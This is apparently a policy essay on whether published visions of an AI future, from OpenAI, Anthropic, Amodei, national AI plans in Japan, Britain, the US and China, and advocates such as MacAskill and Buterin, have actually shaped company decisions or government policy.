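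On 2 July, The Irish Times' *OpenAI proposes handing Trump administration 5% stake* (2026) described early talks about a public ownership deal. OpenAI wanted other labs to hand over similar stakes, but none of Google, Meta or Anthropic had indicated that it would. Each lab had a reason to hold back, since its shares would become less attractive than its rivals' if it alone gave away 5%.

The White House was then deciding when OpenAI could release its most powerful models widely. Fortune (2026) reports that the company had limited its GPT-5.6 models to selected partners under pressure from the administration, and released them to the public on 9 July after officials approved. There is no evidence that the approval depended on the offer. But a company that needs the government's permission has a reason to offer the government a gift, even if it has no vision of shared prosperity.

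### Who would own, vote and get paid

The plans differ most in who would control the shares:

| Plan | Who gives up what | Who controls the shares | Who benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders's bill, June | Owners of the largest AI companies lose half | A federal commission | Everyone in America |
| OpenAI's offer, July | 5% of OpenAI, and of other labs if they join | Undecided | Households, perhaps through Trump Accounts |
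| Anthropic's own fund, October | 5% of Anthropic, possibly more later | Anthropic | Charities or chosen groups |

Sanders proposes a one-time tax of 50%, payable in stock. Companies that run both AI and other businesses would have to separate them, so that the public got half of the AI business. A seven-member commission would vote the public's shares. The president would nominate its members from a bipartisan list from Congress, and the Senate would confirm them. If every share carried one vote, the commission could block an ordinary shareholder decision but would need some support from other shareholders to pass one.

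Sanders's office valued the fund at $7 trillion, which means that the companies would be worth about $14 trillion altogether. A payout of 5% a year would be $350 billion. Divided among roughly 340 million Americans, that comes to about $1,030 each, which is where his promise of more than $1,000 comes from. The same calculation gives much smaller sums for a 5% stake, using the $850 billion at which Stan valued OpenAI in June:

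| Public stake | Value | 5% yearly payout | Per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of the largest AI companies | $7 trillion | $350 billion | $1,030 |
| 5% of the same companies | $700 billion | $35 billion | $103 |
| 5% of OpenAI alone | $42.5 billion | $2.1 billion | $6 |

Six dollars a year would do little to help someone who had lost a job to AI. Even if all the labs joined, people would get about a tenth of what Sanders promised. A 5% stake could become valuable if the companies grew enormously, but its value would have to grow tenfold to match his starting figure.

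His figure also depends on the fund having cash to pay out. If the companies spent all their profits on data centres and paid no dividends, the commission would have to sell 5% of its shares every year to fund the payments. After one year it would own 47.5% of the companies and could no longer be sure of blocking a decision. After ten years it would own about 30%. The commission could make the full payments and keep its votes only if the companies started paying large dividends.

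Sanders's office says that if AI companies lost value, the companies would bear the losses and the government would not. The government would have paid nothing for the shares, but if share prices halved, a 5% payout would fall to about $515 a person, so the public would bear some of the loss too.

OpenAI's offer did not settle whether the government's shares would carry votes. The Next Web (2026) noted that the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation owns 26% of the company and legally controls it, so a government stake might require a new agreement about who controls what. The government also had no established way to accept the shares. It had obtained its Intel stake under the CHIPS Act, a law that subsidises chipmaking, but a deal with the labs would probably need an act of Congress, according to Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor*.

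A public stake could make regulation worse. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) calculates that 2% of a $3 trillion company would be worth $60 billion, and notes that the government would gain financially from helping the company grow. If delaying an unsafe model were expected to cut the company's value by a tenth, officials who ordered the delay would expect the public's fund to lose $6 billion, and voters might get a smaller dividend. Sanders's commission would face the same conflict on a much larger scale, although he wants it to put the public's safety ahead of the return.

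### Anthropic's accounts and Musk's shares

Anthropic supported giving people capital but did not support OpenAI's plan. In a policy paper that Axios quotes, it argued for "universal pre-distributive capital accounts", with priority for people whose jobs AI could disrupt. "Pre-distributive" means people would own assets from the start and earn income from them, instead of waiting for the government to tax those who had become rich. This resembles Bessent's idea of putting shares into individual accounts, except that Trump Accounts are for children and Anthropic gave priority to workers.

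Anthropic might want such accounts but not want this government as a shareholder, because a public stake with voting rights would have given the administration another way to put pressure on the company. The Defense Department had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk in February, and the Commerce Department restricted its models a few months later.

In October Anthropic offered shares without involving the government. According to its *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), Anthropic will commit 5% of its shares to a new fund if stockholders approve. The board can add another 2% for every 50% rise in the company's value above a set baseline. If the baseline were $1 trillion, roughly investors' valuation of Anthropic earlier in the year, the fund would start with $50 billion in shares. If the company's value then rose to $1.5 trillion, the fund's stake could grow to 7%, worth $105 billion.

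Anthropic says the fund might make large donations to charities or pay particular groups directly, such as workers affected by AI. But nobody outside Anthropic has a right to a payment. Anthropic owns the fund through a limited liability company, which, unlike a private foundation, doesn't have to give away a minimum share of its assets each year. Brian Mittendorf, an accounting professor, told Pollard and Grantham-Philips that the announcement was more an intention to do things in the future "than an act now".

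Musk replied to Anthropic's announcement by recommending "giving the shares directly to the public" (Slashdot, *Anthropic Announces 'Public Benefit Fund', Committing 5% of Its Shares*, 2026). The next day he promised every child in America one share in SpaceX, which includes his AI business. On 25 November he raised this to two, one from the company and one from himself. *Musk makes $18 billion SpaceX stock pledge for every kid in America* (Berkowitz, 2026) puts the total at about $18.35 billion for 72 million children, or roughly $255 per child. Berkowitz adds that the gift would probably have little effect on Musk or other investors, because Musk and the company each have billions of shares.

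It is still unclear when the shares will be transferred and which children will get them. Reuters' *Elon Musk Pledges Two SpaceX Shares For Every American Child* (2026) says the transfer will happen in December, while Berkowitz says Musk gave no date. Musk promised shares to every child, but *Elon Musk, SpaceX pledge major stock donations to active Trump Accounts* (Sinkewicz, 2026) reports that they will go to active accounts, so children without one may get nothing.

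If the shares arrive, they will put AI wealth into children's accounts, which is close to what Bessent wanted. But they will be a private gift from one of OpenAI's rivals, and the recipients will have no legal claim to any other lab's profits. Rich donors had also started giving to these accounts before OpenAI published its paper. The computer maker Michael Dell made a large donation in December 2025. In July 2026, Gwynne Shotwell, SpaceX's chief operating officer, promised one share to each of two million accounts.

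### What OpenAI's paper added

The government's interest in owning AI shares is hard to credit to the paper because the interest came first. Trump wanted a national fund before Altman made his offer, and Altman made his offer before OpenAI published anything about the idea. Trump's praise and Sanders's bill came after publication, so the paper could have influenced them, but neither contains anything specific to the paper. Both men could have taken the idea from existing funds such as Alaska's, which Sanders's office mentions.

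There is better evidence that the idea reached the government through Altman. He spoke to senior officials in private, and Semafor describes the April paper as one possible version of what he had already offered them. Private lobbying of this kind can make a document look influential. If OpenAI had never released the paper, Bessent and Lutnick would still have known about the offer, and NOTUS could have revealed it.

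The cost test doesn't provide evidence of the paper's influence either, because the government has given up nothing for the fund and OpenAI hasn't handed over any shares. In comparable cases, the administration bought stakes in Intel and IBM without a vision of life after AGI to persuade it. Its Intel shares had risen nearly 400% by July, which probably did more to persuade Trump of the idea than anything OpenAI wrote.

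Publication did let the public see what OpenAI said it wanted, and object that it was too little or that it was public relations. It also let journalists compare the July offer with the April proposal. Before April, Altman's idea was an offer to a few officials, who could have accepted or rejected it without anyone else knowing.

Abandoning the fund might also become awkward for OpenAI, which plans to sell shares to the public next year. Critics could ask why it hasn't set any aside for it. But OpenAI never promised to do so. It called the ideas exploratory, and made the July offer in the hope that its rivals would do the same. If they refuse, OpenAI can give that as its reason for keeping its 5%.

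### Amodei's coalition of democracies

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei proposed that a coalition of democracies secure the supply of chips, build powerful AI quickly, and keep chips and chipmaking equipment from their adversaries. The coalition would use its lead to gain military superiority. It would also offer a share of AI's benefits to countries that supported it, giving more and more of them a reason to join. Eventually, its remaining rivals might find they were better off if they stopped competing with it.

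He called this an "entente strategy", and credited the name to a forthcoming paper from RAND, an American research institute. The United States was already carrying out part of it:

| Date | What the US government did | Fit with the essay |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Restricted sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China | Close, but two years earlier |
| October 2023 | Extended the limits to chips designed to get around them | Close, but a year earlier |
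| January 2025 | Capped chip sales to most countries, with few limits for close allies | Close, three months later |
| May 2025 | Withdrew the January rule | Poor |
| August 2025 | Allowed some weaker chips into China for 15% of the revenue | Poor |
| December 2025 | Agreed to allow a stronger Nvidia chip into China for a 25% cut | Poor |

The closest match is the chip rule of January 2025, which the Biden administration issued in its last week in office. It divided the world into three groups: eighteen allies and partners could buy chips with few restrictions, most other countries would face caps, and China and other adversaries remained shut out. A country could seek better terms by agreeing to American security requirements. This is much like Amodei's offer of benefits in return for support, though the rule depended more on security and alliances than on whether a country was a democracy.

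But officials were already discussing limits on sales to particular countries when the essay came out in October 2024, and a rule this complicated takes more than a few weeks to write. They were also building on two years of restrictions on China. The essay could have encouraged them to continue, but its effect would be very hard to separate from that of advice from national security officials and researchers who had wanted the same thing for years.

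Amodei's direct lobbying is easier to trace than any influence his essay had. In January 2025 he and Matthew Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, argued in *The Wall Street Journal* for stronger controls. Anthropic later supported the Biden rule and asked the government to tighten it. The company also had a commercial interest in tighter controls, because Chinese labs with fewer chips are weaker competitors.

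Officials in the Biden and Trump administrations could read the same essay, and Amodei made much the same case to both, but Trump's officials withdrew the Biden rule days before companies had to comply with it. Nvidia, which makes most of the chips, argued that China would develop its own if it couldn't buy American ones. Trump also liked getting a share of the sales. Amodei objected publicly when Trump allowed stronger chips into China, but this had no evident effect. The change of president and the prospect of revenue mattered more than the essay did.

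The earlier restrictions pass the cost test because they lost American chipmakers a good deal of business, but they can't be evidence that the essay influenced policy, since they came before it. Trump's decisions to allow chip sales moved policy in the opposite direction and brought in money.

Amodei's proposal to share benefits was no more successful. In 2025 Trump supported large sales of chips to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, neither of which is a democracy, and ordered a programme to help American companies sell complete AI systems abroad. These policies may help the United States keep a lead by keeping other countries dependent on its technology. But they promote sales, whereas Amodei wanted the coalition to offer benefits as a reason to support democracy.

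In 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls on Anthropic. Fortune reports that the company briefly had to disable two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after the department moved to stop foreigners from using them. Amodei had wanted the government to keep chips from adversaries while offering AI's benefits to friendly countries. In this case, the government restricted an American lab's finished models and offered allies nothing in return.

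## Do governments follow their own published visions of an AI society?

A government can carry out the vision it publishes by instructing ministries, spending public money and proposing laws, whereas Amodei could only lobby for his coalition of democracies. A national AI plan is also easier to check than an essay, because officials tend to count what they have done.

Most of these plans describe a future society in a foreword or an opening chapter and then list tasks for departments:

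| Plan | Society promised | One of its tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Japan, January 2016 | "a high-quality, prosperous way of life" | Government research spending of 1% of GDP |
| Britain, January 2025 | "shared economic prosperity" | At least 20 times more public computing power for AI by 2030 |
| United States, July 2025 | A golden age of "human flourishing" | A financial market for computing power |
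| China, August 2025 | An "intelligent society" by 2035 | More than 70% uptake of AI agents and smart devices by 2027 |

A department could finish any of these tasks without bringing the promised society noticeably closer.

### Japan's Society 5.0

The Government of Japan introduced Society 5.0 in *The 5th Science and Technology Basic Plan* (2016), part of a series of five-year plans that began in 1996. It is called 5.0 because it follows hunting, farming, industrial and information societies. The electronics company Hitachi noted that the government also wrote the idea into that year's economic and fiscal policy, which guides budgets.

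Japan's government came very close to its target of spending about 26 trillion yen over the five years of its fifth science and technology plan. The science ministry's *第7期科学技術・イノベーション基本計画について* (2026) puts the total at 25.9 trillion. The second, third and fourth plans, which had no comparable picture of society, reached only 87% to 92% of their targets, but the first plan had no such picture either and exceeded its target. The Council for Science, Technology and Innovation's *第５期科学技術基本計画レビューとりまとめ* (2020) gives only about 23.8 trillion up to the regular budget for 2020, so emergency budgets during the pandemic probably closed much of the gap.

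The council concluded that Society 5.0 was only halfway to taking hold, and blamed a poor definition, vested interests and a lack of urgency. The pandemic had also shown how far behind Japan was in going digital. A ministry could call almost any computer project a step towards Society 5.0, which made the idea a poor focal point. Japan broadly met the plan's more specific targets for start-ups and for cooperation between universities and companies, but missed those for young researchers and women in science. Combined public and private research spending was supposed to reach 4% of GDP, but was still only 3.7% in 2023.

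Japan's next plan, *科学技術・イノベーション基本計画*, which ran from 2021 to 2025, described Society 5.0 as a society that makes possible each person's "diverse well-being". The Cabinet Office monitored 119 indicators of progress. The government had aimed for about 100 areas with working smart-city technology by 2025, and had 141 by March 2024. It also created a Digital Agency in 2021. But some indicators, including healthy life expectancy and an international index of well-being, had no targets, so officials could meet the smart-city target whether or not people's lives improved.

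Society 5.0 kept its central place for ten years. In the OECD's *7th Basic Plan for the Promotion of Science and Technology* (2026), an analyst explains that the newest plan shifts the emphasis from Society 5.0 to basic research, economic growth and economic security. Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi said the plan would help realise "a stronger and more prosperous Japan", according to the Prime Minister's Office of Japan's *Council for Science, Technology and Innovation* (2026). JST's *The Cabinet Approved 7th Science, Technology and Innovation Basic Plan* (2026) gives the government's new target for research investment as 60 trillion yen. The previous target was 30 trillion, although the new total may include money that the old one left out. Japan was evidently able to plan for more research without Society 5.0 as its main theme.

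The vision did not make Japan a leader in AI either. Jiji Press' *Japan Govt Adopts 1st Basic Plan on AI* (2025) reported that the cabinet admitted that Japan trailed even some countries with smaller economies and that the gap was growing. Japan had tried to leap ahead of the world with its Fifth Generation project more than forty years earlier.

### Britain's fifty recommendations

The technology investor Matt Clifford wrote the UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025) at the request of ministers. The government accepted 47 of its 50 numbered recommendations outright when the plan came out, according to the law firm Wiggin's *AI Opportunities Action Plan is published*. This makes the link between the document and government decisions unusually clear.

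A year later, the UK government published a progress report, also called *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2026). By ministers' own assessment, they had met their commitments on 38 of the 50 recommendations. Lewis Silkin's *AI report card update* (2026) pointed out that they had met only half of the recommendations on regulation. A proposed "sandbox", in which companies could try out AI products that current rules hold back, had only reached the stage of a call for evidence.

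Some of the 38 look like real effects of the plan, because they came after its publication, closely match its text and cost public money. Clifford recommended "AI Growth Zones", where data centres would get faster planning decisions and easier access to power. The government has since designated five, promised each £5 million to encourage local use of AI, and offered energy discounts in some of them. It also set up a Sovereign AI Unit with up to £500 million for British AI companies. Unlike OpenAI's public wealth fund, which is meant to pay citizens, the unit is meant to help companies grow.

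Other achievements in the progress report began under an earlier government. AI now helps to read a third of the health service's chest X-rays, but the fund that pays for this dates from 2023. The decision to build Isambard-AI, a supercomputer in Bristol that accounts for most of the growth in public computing power, also dates from 2023. The UK government reported that public computing power rose from 2 to 21 exaFLOPs (a measure of computing speed) between 2024 and 2025. Nearly all of the promised expansion is still to come, because the target for 2030 is 420 exaFLOPs, which would require growth of about 82% every year.

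Computing for other kinds of science was one problem outside the numbered list. Clifford left it out of his review but urged the government to settle it as soon as possible. The National Audit Office's *UK research infrastructure better reflects national priorities but university maintenance lags* found that the current national supercomputer will close 13 months before its replacement is ready.

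The official figures show much less evidence of the promised prosperity. The plan included an estimate that AI could add £400 billion to the economy by 2030. A minister said in UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that the number came from a report commissioned by Google. The government's own central estimate is now £120 billion, within a range of £55 billion to £140 billion that it calls "hugely uncertain". Ministers also cite £68 billion of investment pledged since January 2025, but a *Guardian* investigation, described in the trade publication Capacity, questioned whether some data-centre investments were new and whether the jobs existed. The government has counted a million courses delivered towards a goal of training 10 million workers, but one worker can take several courses, and finishing one doesn't guarantee a better job.

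Spotlight on Corruption's *Zoned Out* (2026) adds that the government pursued the Growth Zones without a national public consultation, while businesses dominated access to ministers. The public therefore had little say in how the government pursued prosperity for them.

By October 2026 the government's emphasis had changed. The package in HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) includes £415 million for biosecurity, cyber defence and the AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models. The chancellor, John Healey, promised an approach that "doesn't leave workers behind" and set aside £10 million a year to study how AI will change jobs.

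### America's 103 recommendations

The White House presented its AI Action Plan as a way to win a race. Its objective was to achieve "the President's vision of global AI dominance" (quoted in CNAS, 2025). Researchers at CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, observed that the plan dealt mostly with near-term actions and drew on more than 10,000 public responses. President Trump signed three executive orders alongside the plan to put parts of it into effect.

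The Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026), an outside audit that required public evidence of progress, is the best check on how far the plan was carried out. By 27 August 2026, the administration had completed 7 of the 103 recommendations, partly carried out 54, and was working on another 9. The auditors could not verify progress on the remaining 33, but some of that work may be secret, so these aren't necessarily failures.

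Departments did best on tasks they could complete by publishing something or setting up a programme. They produced guidance on AI literacy, evaluations of Chinese models and a way for agencies to buy AI products. They produced much less when they needed Congress, builders or foreign governments to act. The auditors found no completed data centre and no measurable cut in permitting times that they could attribute to the plan. The government had received 78 applications to a programme for exporting American AI, but had not publicly named any priority packages. The proposed market for computing power did not exist.

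The plan also offers workers very little so far compared with the golden age described in its introduction. The Department of Labor announced about $50 million in grants for rapid retraining, or roughly 30 cents per American worker.

President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI gave agencies deadlines. A year later, the White House's *Key AI Accomplishments* (2024) reported that they had finished all of the more than 100 actions due by then on schedule. The administration was counting its own successes, and many of the actions were reports or guidelines, so this record isn't directly comparable with the Wilson Center's count. Still, a legal order with dates is easier to enforce than a recommendation, even without a vision of a golden age. It is also easy to undo, and Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office.

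### China's AI Plus

China's guidelines contain the most precise timetable for social change. The targets are for uptake of AI agents and smart devices to pass 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030, and for China to become an intelligent society by 2035. Ministries and provinces are to spread AI through science, industry, consumption, welfare, government and international cooperation.

It is too early to check the first target, and the result will depend heavily on what officials count. A phone with a built-in chatbot might qualify even if its owner never uses the chatbot. Local officials also have career reasons to report success. Even honestly reported figures would measure only the use of AI, which could rise to 90% while many people became worse off.

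The name "AI Plus" also predates the August 2025 guidelines. Premier Li Qiang used it in his annual report to the legislature in March 2024, and the city of Beijing published its own AI Plus plan that July. The phrase adapts "Internet Plus", the name of a 2015 programme. These efforts began before the national guidelines, which may have given them more weight and a common timetable.

### Research on national AI strategies

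Scholars have mostly studied the wording of such documents. Jascha Bareis and Christian Katzenbach (2022) compared the futures described in policy papers from China, the United States, France and Germany. According to Oldenburg and Papyshev's *The Stories We Govern By*, the study's main finding was that all four governments presented AI as inevitable and disruptive, and used the uncertainty about its future to argue for political leadership. The countries differed in the cultural, political and economic futures they imagined.

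This is good evidence that governments with very different politics justify their AI policies in similar ways. Bareis and Katzenbach also claim that the visions affect conduct by creating a "lock-in", because investments require returns and promises have to be kept, but comparing texts can't establish that. The later record is mixed. Japan moved Society 5.0 out of the centre of its plans with little apparent difficulty. Britain fits the idea better, since its government kept adding money after cutting its estimate of the benefits by more than two-thirds. But much of the new money was for security, and fear of cyberattacks would explain that without any lock-in.

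Oldenburg and Papyshev presented a study at a 2025 AI ethics conference on how stories about AI risk limit what governments consider. They chose one text from each of three camps: a warning about extinction from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Andreessen's manifesto, and a statement of research philosophy from the Distributed AI Research Institute, which focuses on present harms. They compared how the texts present the future, social values, the role of technology and how much people can still change.

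Oldenburg and Papyshev argue that each story leaves out some options. People who expect a catastrophe favour central control, those who expect abundance reject regulation, and some critics of present harms nearly give up on reform. An official who accepted one of these stories might well never consider a modest rule for AI in hospitals. But none of the three texts came from a government, and Oldenburg and Papyshev didn't compare them with any government's decisions. Their analysis supports the more cautious claim in their abstract that such narratives have the "potential" to enter policymaking.

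They also describe research by Bakiner (2023), who analysed 302 responses to the European Union's draft AI Act and found that companies, campaigners and others held conflicting ideas of what AI is and how far the law should guide it. Those responses were at least addressed to people who were writing a law. To find out whether the responses influenced the law, a researcher would have to compare successive drafts and trace changes to particular responses.

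### Steering or relabelling?

A national strategy may steer ministries towards work they would otherwise have neglected, or it may gather their existing plans under one name. Examples of the second are easy to find, including Britain's supercomputer and China's local plans. In the US, the Department of Energy had identified 16 federal sites for data centres three months before Trump's plan appeared. A national programme that gives American researchers access to computing power, one of the successes in the Wilson Center's audit, began as a pilot under Biden.

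In *What do we Know About Labour's AI Policy, and will it Work?*, Critch and Luke trace British enthusiasm for AI from Theresa May's industrial strategy through Boris Johnson's National AI Strategy and Rishi Sunak's global summit. They think the frequent new agendas have left basic problems such as expensive electricity unsolved, and in *A Critical Appraisal of Labour's AI Agenda* they call the pattern "hyperactive incrementalism". If they are right, a new strategy can hinder progress, because officials have to start again before anyone has evaluated the last one.

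Not everything governments did under these plans was relabelled existing work. Britain had no AI Growth Zones before Clifford recommended them, and American agencies changed how they handle data-centre permits after an order that came with the plan. A shared name can also help, as French planners found when they brought industries together around common forecasts. A mayor who wants money for sensors has a better case if the finance ministry has already endorsed Society 5.0. The progress reports don't separate new spending from old, so we would need departments' budgets from before each plan to work out how much was new.

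The plans seem to have steered governments on a modest number of specific tasks, especially those that a department could carry out alone with money it already had. There is much less evidence that anyone used the plans' descriptions of a future society to choose between policies, and the descriptions may have too little detail for that. *Acceleration is not a strategy* (2026), by the British think tank IPPR, argues that governments have "struggled to articulate a clear vision" of what it would mean for AI to go well. The phrase "shared economic prosperity" would not help an official choose between a data centre and a retraining scheme, because supporters of either could say it serves that goal.

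## Do visions from advocates and scholars move developers or officials?

Some philosophers and campaigners think governments' plans lack a picture of a good future that helps people decide what to do now, and that they can supply one. Most of them work at universities or nonprofits. They have no AI models to sell, so their influence is easier to separate from commercial motives, but they also have no lab or ministry to carry out their ideas.

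### The case for describing a good future

Backcasting, a method from futures research, starts from a goal and works back to the present by asking what would have to happen just before each step. Asking only what could go wrong leaves a planner with an enormous number of possibilities to consider. RAND (2025) describes a June 2024 workshop in Washington that applied backcasting to AI, together with lessons from history. Participants imagined themselves in a future they wanted and then described how the world might have got there. The organisers ran it as a pilot and hoped to use the method more widely with policymakers.

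Advocates also argue that avoiding disaster isn't enough. In *Better Futures*, a series of essays from the research group Forethought, William MacAskill treats surviving and flourishing as separate problems, and he thinks flourishing deserves more attention. To see why, suppose humanity has an 80% chance of surviving and, if it survives, will achieve 10% of the value of the best possible future. The expected value is 0.8 × 0.1, or 8% of the maximum. Guaranteeing survival would raise this only to 10%, while making the surviving future as good as possible would raise it to 80%.

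However, nobody can measure what share of the best possible future we are on track to achieve, and people may be able to do much less about the larger problem. *Summary of William MacAskill's "Better Futures"* notes that MacAskill himself calls this doubt "the strongest argument against the better futures perspective".

The third argument is that people need something to work for. Rudolf Laine and Florence Hinder argued in 2024 that focusing only on catastrophe might help cause it. They cite as an example Altman's claim that he became interested in AI because of Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had spent years warning about it. But if a warning can inspire someone to build AI, a vision of abundance presumably can too. The experiments on utopian thinking also gave only mixed support to the idea that hope makes people act.

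A better reason to write visions may be that some people who build AI are resigned to outcomes they don't want. Teslo met someone at a large lab who expected AI to rule humanity permanently. He told her this was "not my preferred outcome", but he could see no other option after superintelligence. A convincing account of how people could stay in charge might change what someone like him works on. It would have to address his reasons for thinking they can't, as well as describe the result.

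In September 2026, Google DeepMind gave a prominent platform to one advocate, Stephen Cave, who directs a centre on the future of intelligence at Cambridge. In *Principles for a New Utopianism*, Cave (2026) argued that if AGI is going to transform society, people must decide which transformations they want. He proposed learning from the turmoil of the twentieth century and adopting a "pragmatic utopianism of humility and hope".

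Cave's essay appeared on the website of the new DeepMind Institute, whose directors are Shane Legg, Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, all senior figures at Google or its AI lab. But the institute describes its essays as "conversation starters" that don't represent Google's official view, so publishing it didn't commit the company to anything. Officials would probably find a companion essay by Julian Jacobs and Alex Imas more useful, since they evaluate eleven policies for dealing with economic disruption.

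In *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute*, Constantin (2026) reported that Legg called slower releases of new models "worth considering". Legg was responding to Amodei's call to slow down, published four days before the institute's launch.

### Whose utopia?

Describing a future that most people like is hard. In *Why Describing Utopia Goes Badly*, Holden Karnofsky reports collecting utopias from existing books, adding some of his own and asking several hundred people to rate them. None averaged as high as 4 out of 5. The most popular description included little about daily life, but in it everyone could do what they wanted and afford whatever they needed. A utopia centred on government scored very badly, although most respondents were on the political left.

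Karnofsky, a philanthropist who later joined Anthropic, thinks detailed utopias tend to sound dull, homogeneous and alien. They leave out the conflicts and challenges that give people satisfaction. They describe a particular way of life, which will suit only some readers, and they change so much at once that readers miss things they value about the present. A writer can avoid these problems by promising only freedom and choice, but then readers struggle to picture the result. In *Visualizing Utopia*, he still tried to find a way to describe a utopia that readers would find both appealing and easy to picture.

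His survey was informal, and a vision doesn't always need wide appeal. A government has to consider the public's tastes, but a lab that wants to hire a few hundred engineers only needs a vision that appeals to them.

In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), MacAskill proposes aiming for an intermediate stage he calls viatopia, a society that is "on track for a near-best future", whatever that future turns out to be. He compares it to a teenager who doesn't know what to do in life but gets a good education to keep their options open. A viatopia might have material abundance, very little risk of catastrophe and ways of avoiding war. Its people would also keep many possible futures open while they worked out what they valued.

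MacAskill rejects designing an ideal society because earlier generations' utopias often look terrible to their descendants. He also thinks Popper's method of fixing one problem at a time is inadequate, because superintelligence will bring many huge problems at once and people will have to choose among them. For example, they will have to decide whether to speed AI up to cure diseases or slow it down to gain wisdom and security. He is right that Popper's method doesn't settle this, but viatopia doesn't settle it either, since his provisional list includes both abundance and safety and supporters of either course could appeal to it.

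MacAskill is more specific in Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), although he warns that he hasn't vetted the proposals deeply. One proposal is that major new laws and institutions should expire unless lawmakers renew them. The founders of Intelsat, an international satellite project, began with interim agreements and started negotiating permanent ones five years later. MacAskill believes this helped persuade countries other than the United States to join. Legislators could adopt a renewal clause without agreeing on what an ideal society looks like.

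MacAskill also argues that a country leading in AI should offer to share the benefits, because 80% of a very large pie is better than an 80% chance of the whole pie. Both options give the same amount on average, so the guaranteed share is better only if each extra slice is worth less than the one before. A president who thought controlling everything was far better than controlling most of it would still gamble.

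### From imagined worlds to money and companies

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that works on threats to humanity's survival, held a contest in 2022 for plausible, hopeful visions of a world with AGI. FLI's *Worldbuilding competition* puts the prize money at up to $100,000, while *World Builders Put Happy Face On Superintelligent AI* (2022) puts it at $140,000. Teams submitted 144 entries, and 20 reached the final.

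The entrants had to write a timeline of how their world came about, which most of the labs' visions don't include. But their worlds had little in common. *Here are the finalists from FLI's $100K Worldbuilding Contest* describes one in which people chose their government by lottery and used AI to talk to animals. A Kenyan team imagined "digital nations" replacing today's political divisions. Variety is good in a contest, but twenty different worlds don't give labs or governments a focal point.

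FLI hoped the entries would "inspire real-world initiatives". It made a podcast about imagined worlds, but there is no clear evidence that any entry influenced a company or a law. According to CSER's *FLI Worldbuilding Contest* (2022), second prize went to a team from two Cambridge research centres, one of which was Cave's. This connects the contest to the DeepMind essay only weakly, because Cave had been studying stories about AI for years.

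The Foresight Institute, which Drexler co-founded, published two scenarios for 2035 in August 2025 under the name AI Pathways. In the first, "Tool AI", people use powerful systems that have little ability to act by themselves. The second follows "d/acc", an idea from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum. According to Foresight's *Two new AI futures mapped out*, the forecasting site Metaculus published questions about key milestones, with $5,000 in prizes for comments.

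Like the chip roadmap, these questions let readers check whether events are following the scenario. But no supplier or customer depends on anyone reaching the milestones, and the leading labs have since moved away from Tool AI by giving agents more and more work.

Buterin set out d/acc in November 2023, a month after Andreessen's manifesto. The "d" stands for several words, including defensive, decentralised and democratic. He wanted to speed up technologies that make it easier to protect people than to attack them, such as vaccines, air filters and secure software. In 2024 Entrepreneur First, an investor that helps people start companies, launched a programme called "def/acc" for founders working on defensive technology. The borrowed name makes this the clearest case of an advocate's vision leading others to set something up. Some of those founders might have started security or biotechnology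 companies anyway.

The idea also reached Matt Clifford, a co-founder of Entrepreneur First who later wrote Britain's AI Opportunities Action Plan, but that plan is mostly about computing power, skills and AI adoption. In January 2025 Buterin proposed a much more demanding measure, a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90% to 99% for a year or two in an emergency, but no government has adopted it.

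In January 2026 Buterin also set aside more than $40 million of his own cryptocurrency for open and secure software, hardware and biotechnology. This passes the cost test, but it only shows that he believes what he wrote. His largest gift to the field, about $665 million in cryptocurrency to FLI, came in 2021, two years before he described d/acc.

The same people appear in several of these projects. Buterin and Anthony Aguirre, who leads the Future of Life Institute (FLI), both contributed to Foresight's scenarios, and FLI's *Envisioning positive futures with technology* promotes those scenarios. Aguirre also wrote an essay in favour of tool-like AI, and *Keep The Future Human* offers more than $100,000 for creative work that spreads its ideas. These projects have given people in a small movement money and reasons to work together, but have had much less visible effect on people outside it.

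### Warnings to the same readers

Warnings have attracted more attention, though not always the intended response. *AI risk and policy forecasts from Metaculus and FLI* reports that the Future of Life Institute's open letter of March 2023, which called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems, gained over 25,000 signatures in five weeks. No leading lab paused, and Elon Musk, who had signed the letter, announced a new AI company, xAI, that July.

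Musk had reacted similarly to an earlier warning. Goertzel (2026) recalls in *The Depth-Psychology of Dario's Precalculatedly Abortive "AI Slowdown"* that Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* alarmed Musk, who then set out to build AGI himself.

"Situational Awareness", a 165-page series of essays that Leopold Aschenbrenner published in June 2024, combined a warning with a call to race. Aschenbrenner, who had worked on OpenAI's superalignment team, argued that AGI was plausible by 2027, that the labs were failing to protect their secrets from China, and that the US government would eventually run a national project to build AGI. Five months later, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to develop AGI.

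The commission made its recommendation after the essays were published, and the recommendation closely matches them. It is less clear whether the essays led to it, because others in Washington also wanted a race with China, and one of the commissioners was an adviser to the head of Palantir, which sells AI software to the military. In any case, the government has left private companies to build the most powerful models.

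The essays had a clearer effect on investors. Aschenbrenner started a hedge fund with the same name, and by the summer of 2025 it managed more than $1.5 billion. His backers were betting on his forecast that AI would advance quickly and need far more chips and electricity, but investing didn't require them to do anything about the dangers.

*AI 2027* had the most senior confirmed reader, Vice President JD Vance. In May 2025, less than two months after it came out, he told the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat that he had read it and was worried about the subject. Douthat had just interviewed its lead author, Kokotajlo. When Douthat asked whether the United States might pause AI development, Vance wondered whether China would pause too, and feared what would happen if it didn't.

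A player in the two-lab model who doesn't trust the other side would reason the same way. *AI 2027* may even have strengthened this reasoning, since it shows the two countries racing each other. In July the administration published its plan to win the AI race. The plan did recommend research on understanding and controlling AI systems, but many people had asked for that before *AI 2027* came out.

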